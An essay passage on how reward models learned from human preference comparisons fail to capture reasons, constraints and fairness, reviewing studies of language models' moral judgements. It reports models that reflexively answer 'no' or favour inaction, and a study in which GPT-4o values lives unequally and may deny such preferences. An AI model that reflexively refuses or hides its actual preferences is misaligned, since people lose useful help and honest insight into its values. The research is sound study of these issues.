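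The records used for this training contain very little about people's reasons. A widely used collection from the AI company Anthropic has one column for the answer a person chose and one for the answer she rejected. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 entries from this collection by the main value each expressed. They labelled 37 per cent "information seeking" and 31 per cent "wisdom/knowledge", but only 3 per cent, or about 200 entries, were about justice and rights. The labels describe topics as much as values, so an answer about taxes labelled "information seeking" might also raise a question of fairness. Still, a reward model trained on this collection has few examples of what people think about justice, and probably fewer in which justice and welfare conflict.

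Suppose a manager asks a chatbot whether to tell his staff about coming job losses, and an annotator prefers the answer that advises him to be honest. She may think that a lie would be discovered and destroy trust, or she may think that the staff have a right to know. She chooses the same answer in either case, so the reward model learns to score honest advice more highly, but not whether she would still want honesty if the lie could never be discovered.

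The method also has trouble with constraints. Suppose another annotator never approves of a lie and so chooses the honest answer every time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability of a choice reaches 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. A larger penalty for lying therefore always fits her choices better, and the developers' settings determine where the penalty stops growing. Say it stops at 5. If two answers are otherwise equal, the reward model predicts that she will choose the honest one with probability 0.99. But if the lie would do 7 units more good, its reward is 2 higher, and the model wrongly predicts that she will approve of it with probability 0.88.

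If none of her comparisons included such a beneficial lie, the developers could not detect this error. Further training can then make the error matter more, because the language model learns to produce whatever answers score highest, including kinds that no annotator has compared.

### Treating preferences as values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe much of AI research as "preferentist", meaning that researchers represent people's values by their preferences and those preferences by a reward or utility function, then design AI systems to satisfy them.

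One of their objections is that preference is a "thin" idea, because it only ranks one option above another. "Thick" ideas such as honesty, health or beauty also describe what is good about an option. People build their preferences out of thick ideas, so predicting what a person will prefer in a new case requires knowing that person's reasons. For example, the two teachers who cover the names on exam papers would have different preferences if nobody were going to read the marks.

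Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that a reward that depends only on the present situation cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise. Suppose a man has £20 and can give it to a friend or to a charity. Whether he should give it to the friend may depend on what he promised last week, so the description of his situation has to include the promise. Developers can include it, but they have to know in advance that promises matter.

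A third objection is that a single score implies people can always compare their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who could stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may think that neither choice is better, without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equally good, an extra £100 in the rich country should persuade her to move, but it probably wouldn't. If she is forced to choose and picks each country about half the time, a Bradley–Terry model will give both countries about the same score, just as it would for someone who doesn't care where she lives. Cases like hers may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models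 of rational preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They still accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

Their critique supports asking people for reasons, but an answer such as "because it's fair" would not show whether someone values fairness for its own sake or only as a means.

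In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. A paper without a definition can still describe a system that works well, but if it claims that the system is aligned with human values, readers can't tell whether this means that people choose the system's answers, that the system makes their lives go better, or that it respects what they value for its own sake. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that the growing use of language models in place of human annotators could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values involved.

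### Whether a more flexible model would help

Defenders of reward models can reply that models A and B are unrealistically simple. A real reward model is a large network that can respond to almost any feature of a text, including promises, rights and how people came to have what they have. A utility function can fit any sufficiently consistent choices, and some AI researchers go further, holding that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximizing a reward. On this view, if people care about fairness for its own sake, a flexible enough network will learn to represent it.

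This doesn't help if welfare and fairness always rise together in the councillor's comparisons. A network that can behave like either model A or model B can fit her choices equally well as either one, so something other than her choices must determine which it learns. For example, developers often add a small penalty for large weights, based on the sum of their squares. Among pairs of weights that add up to 2, 1 and 1 have the smallest sum of squares (2, compared with 4 for 2 and 0). In this simple case the penalty would select model B, even if she cared only about welfare. A method that used as few features as possible would instead select either model A or a model that includes only fairness.

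Extra flexibility makes the problem worse because it adds more ways to fit the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits just as well, and it doesn't help predict what she will buy next week.

The defence works better once the comparisons include conflicts. Given enough pairs in which the fairer budget does less good, a flexible network could learn that the councillor cares about fairness, even if nobody told it to look for fairness. A model built only on welfare could never learn this. A network that had learned her choices in every possible case, including every removal test, could predict whatever she would choose. The defence is therefore right about what reward models can represent, but developers still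 need comparisons that show which of the possible models is correct.

### What language models' answers show about their values

Researchers face the same problem when they try to infer what a language model values from its answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how often two OpenAI models advised killing one person to save several, in 1,000 requests for each case. GPT-4o said yes to diverting the trolley 41.5 per cent of the time and never said yes to pushing the man off the footbridge. o1-mini said yes 99.2 per cent of the time to diverting the trolley and 40.1 per cent of the time to pushing the man. GPT-4o's answers are consistent with a constraint against using a person as a means, but they could also come from a habit of advising people to do nothing, or of saying no.

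Other research makes these habits a serious possibility. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 people from a representative American sample. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group, and preferred inaction more strongly in dilemmas that set moral rules against the greater good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models showed this stronger preference whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so a constraint against breaking moral rules can't be the whole explanation.

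A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering no. They reversed their advice when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite. People did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases, while the original model and a version fine-tuned on psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such problems. The study suggests that training a model to give answers people approve of can produce an unintended pattern that looks like a moral constraint, though it covered only one family of models, and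 turning a model into a chatbot involves more than learning from people's comparisons of answers.

Asking about the same outcomes in two ways can distinguish a preference for an outcome from a preference for inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a badly injured deer that a friend could kill to end its suffering. In one version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and people are asked whether to have him kill the deer. In the other, he is about to kill it, and they are asked whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes and then no, while someone who wants it to live should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, which suggests a preference for inaction rather than for either outcome.

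Lee and colleagues put 218 such pairs to eight models. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate of double noes, but it often chose to intervene in both versions, so a low rate doesn't mean a model's answers are consistent. Prompting the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced double noes but sometimes increased double yeses.

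These rates are probably higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a language model's imitations of five kinds of moral philosopher disagreed. The rate of double noes averaged about 30 per cent for these scenarios and 17 per cent for a random sample of all the valid ones.

Two noes also aren't always a mistake. Someone might think that the friend should decide what happens to the deer and that she herself shouldn't interfere either way. That is a constraint on her own acts, but Lee and colleagues would count it as a bias. A further version could leave the decision entirely to her. For example, there could be two machines, each with a button that brings about one of the outcomes, so that she has to press a button whichever she prefers.

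Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about these judgements could not be upheld. Most of the models in these studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the numbers may not apply to newer ones.

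### Whether a language model values some things as means

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested more directly whether language models value some things because of what they lead to. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and calculated the utilities that best fitted its choices. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked option A would appear indifferent. That is better than crediting it with a preference, but it still hides the reason for the model's answers.

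To test whether models value some things only as means, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee who works hard has a 70 per cent chance of promotion, and one who doesn't has a 20 per cent chance. If a model gives promotion a utility of 10 and no promotion 0, and values hard work only as a means to promotion, hard work should have a utility of 7 and slacking 2. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit remained poor when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so the method doesn't simply fit any numbers.

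The test shows that some of the models' utilities reflect what things usually lead to, but not that a model would stop favouring hard work if it no longer led to promotion. People often praise hard work and promotion together in writing, so a model could have learned to favour both without treating one as a means to the other. In a removal test, researchers would tell the model that the job has already gone to someone else, then check whether the utility of hard work falls to that of slacking. The same test would be more relevant here with a fair procedure as the starting situation and peace as the final one.

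It is also unclear how far fitted utilities describe stable values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they say a model with such preferences may deny them if asked outright. Either the denial or the number could be misleading. Li describes work by Khan and colleagues suggesting that the cultural values language models appear to hold often result from how researchers test for them.

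### Training models on different moral theories

In June 2026, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues published *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, in which they trained models on moral theories and tested how far the training spread. They started with a small model, Mistral 7B, that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then wrote four sets of principles, or "constitutions", based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics, and serving human purposes while deferring to human authority. A larger model used one constitution at a time to revise answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop.

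Each model's training set had 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half revised answers to harmful requests. Some training sets covered many kinds of harmful request, while others covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The models trained on only one kind became safer on other kinds too. They also tended to agree with statements that fitted their constitution. For example, the model trained narrowly on consequentialist answers agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. But the four constitutions differed in how well their effects carried over to new cases.

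A consequentialist and a Kantian will both refuse to help a thief, so if the revised answers had been just "no", they would have been the same under either constitution. The full answers could include traces of the reasons for refusing, and the models seem to have learned from them.

However, the evidence that the models acquired different moral outlooks comes from asking them whether a statement was "something you would say". People's stated principles often don't match the punishments they choose, and a model's stated principles may not match its choices either. A stronger test would be to give the consequentialist and Kantian models cases in which one violation prevents two, and see whether they advise different actions. The test would also need reworded versions of each case, in case one of the models had only learned to answer "no" more often.

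### Better comparisons, reasons and agreements

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons in which fairness and welfare conflict. A developer could ask annotators to compare two plans for distributing emergency grants, one that helps more families and one that treats equal claims equally. Another version could remove the practical benefits of fairness by specifying that the families will never learn how the grants were allocated. A third could ask whether to commit one violation of fairness to prevent two, which would distinguish treating fairness as a goal from treating it as a constraint. Annotators would have to believe these scenarios, so developers would need the same checks that psychologists use.

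It also matters who made each choice. Suppose half of the annotators fit model A and the other half fit model B. When welfare and fairness rise together, all of them will choose the better budget with probability 0.88. When welfare rises by 1 and fairness falls by 2, their average probability of choosing that budget will be about 0.57. A single model fitted to everyone's choices would give welfare a weight of about 1.43 and fairness about 0.57, which doesn't describe any of the annotators. Developers can detect the two groups if each annotator compares several pairs in which welfare and fairness conflict, and if they keep each annotator's answers together.

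Developers can also ask for reasons. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a collection of 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations, with explanations. A model trained on the collection can list honesty as a reason against a lie that protects a friend's feelings and the friend's well-being as a reason for it, instead of giving one overall score. Human annotators checked a sample of the entries, and all three annotators approved of 91 per cent of the sample.

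This keeps apart considerations that a reward model would combine, and it treats duties and rights as separate categories. But the reasons come from a language model, not from the people whose values are in question, and people can easily approve of a reason on a list. Sorensen and colleagues also define values as "intrinsic goods or ideals", yet their model lists efficiency as a value for a driver, who presumably wants it as a means of getting somewhere. They assume that the listed values are ultimate without testing whether they are. Reasons would be more useful for deciding what to ask next. If an annotator says she chose a fair plan to avoid resentment, the next comparison can offer an unfair plan that nobody will resent.

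A third approach is to ask what people would agree to. Contractualism is the view, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Levine and colleagues, recommends a version for AI systems, which, like people, increasingly have to handle complicated social situations with limited time and information. "Resource-rational" reasoning makes the best use of what is available. For example, a system that manages a clinic's waiting list might normally follow first come, first served, and work out what all the patients could accept only when someone arrives with an unusual emergency.

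*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also starts from limited time and computing power, but assumes more about what people value. It treats moral theories as strategies that suit different problems under those limits, and argues against simply training AI to imitate human judgements. It defines the true moral value of a series of actions by the welfare in the situations they produce, with later welfare counting for less. The formula can include relations between people, so equality can be an ultimate goal. But unless the description of a situation records who did what, a constraint on actions can only be a shortcut to good results. Someone who holds the constraint for its own sake would say this leaves out what she cares about.

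A contractualist doesn't have to make this assumption, because people can agree on a rule for different reasons. Both teachers would accept a rule that everyone must cover the names when marking, and an AI system that followed it would satisfy them both without knowing their reasons. But the system would need to know those reasons if the school stopped using the marks and asked whether to keep the rule.
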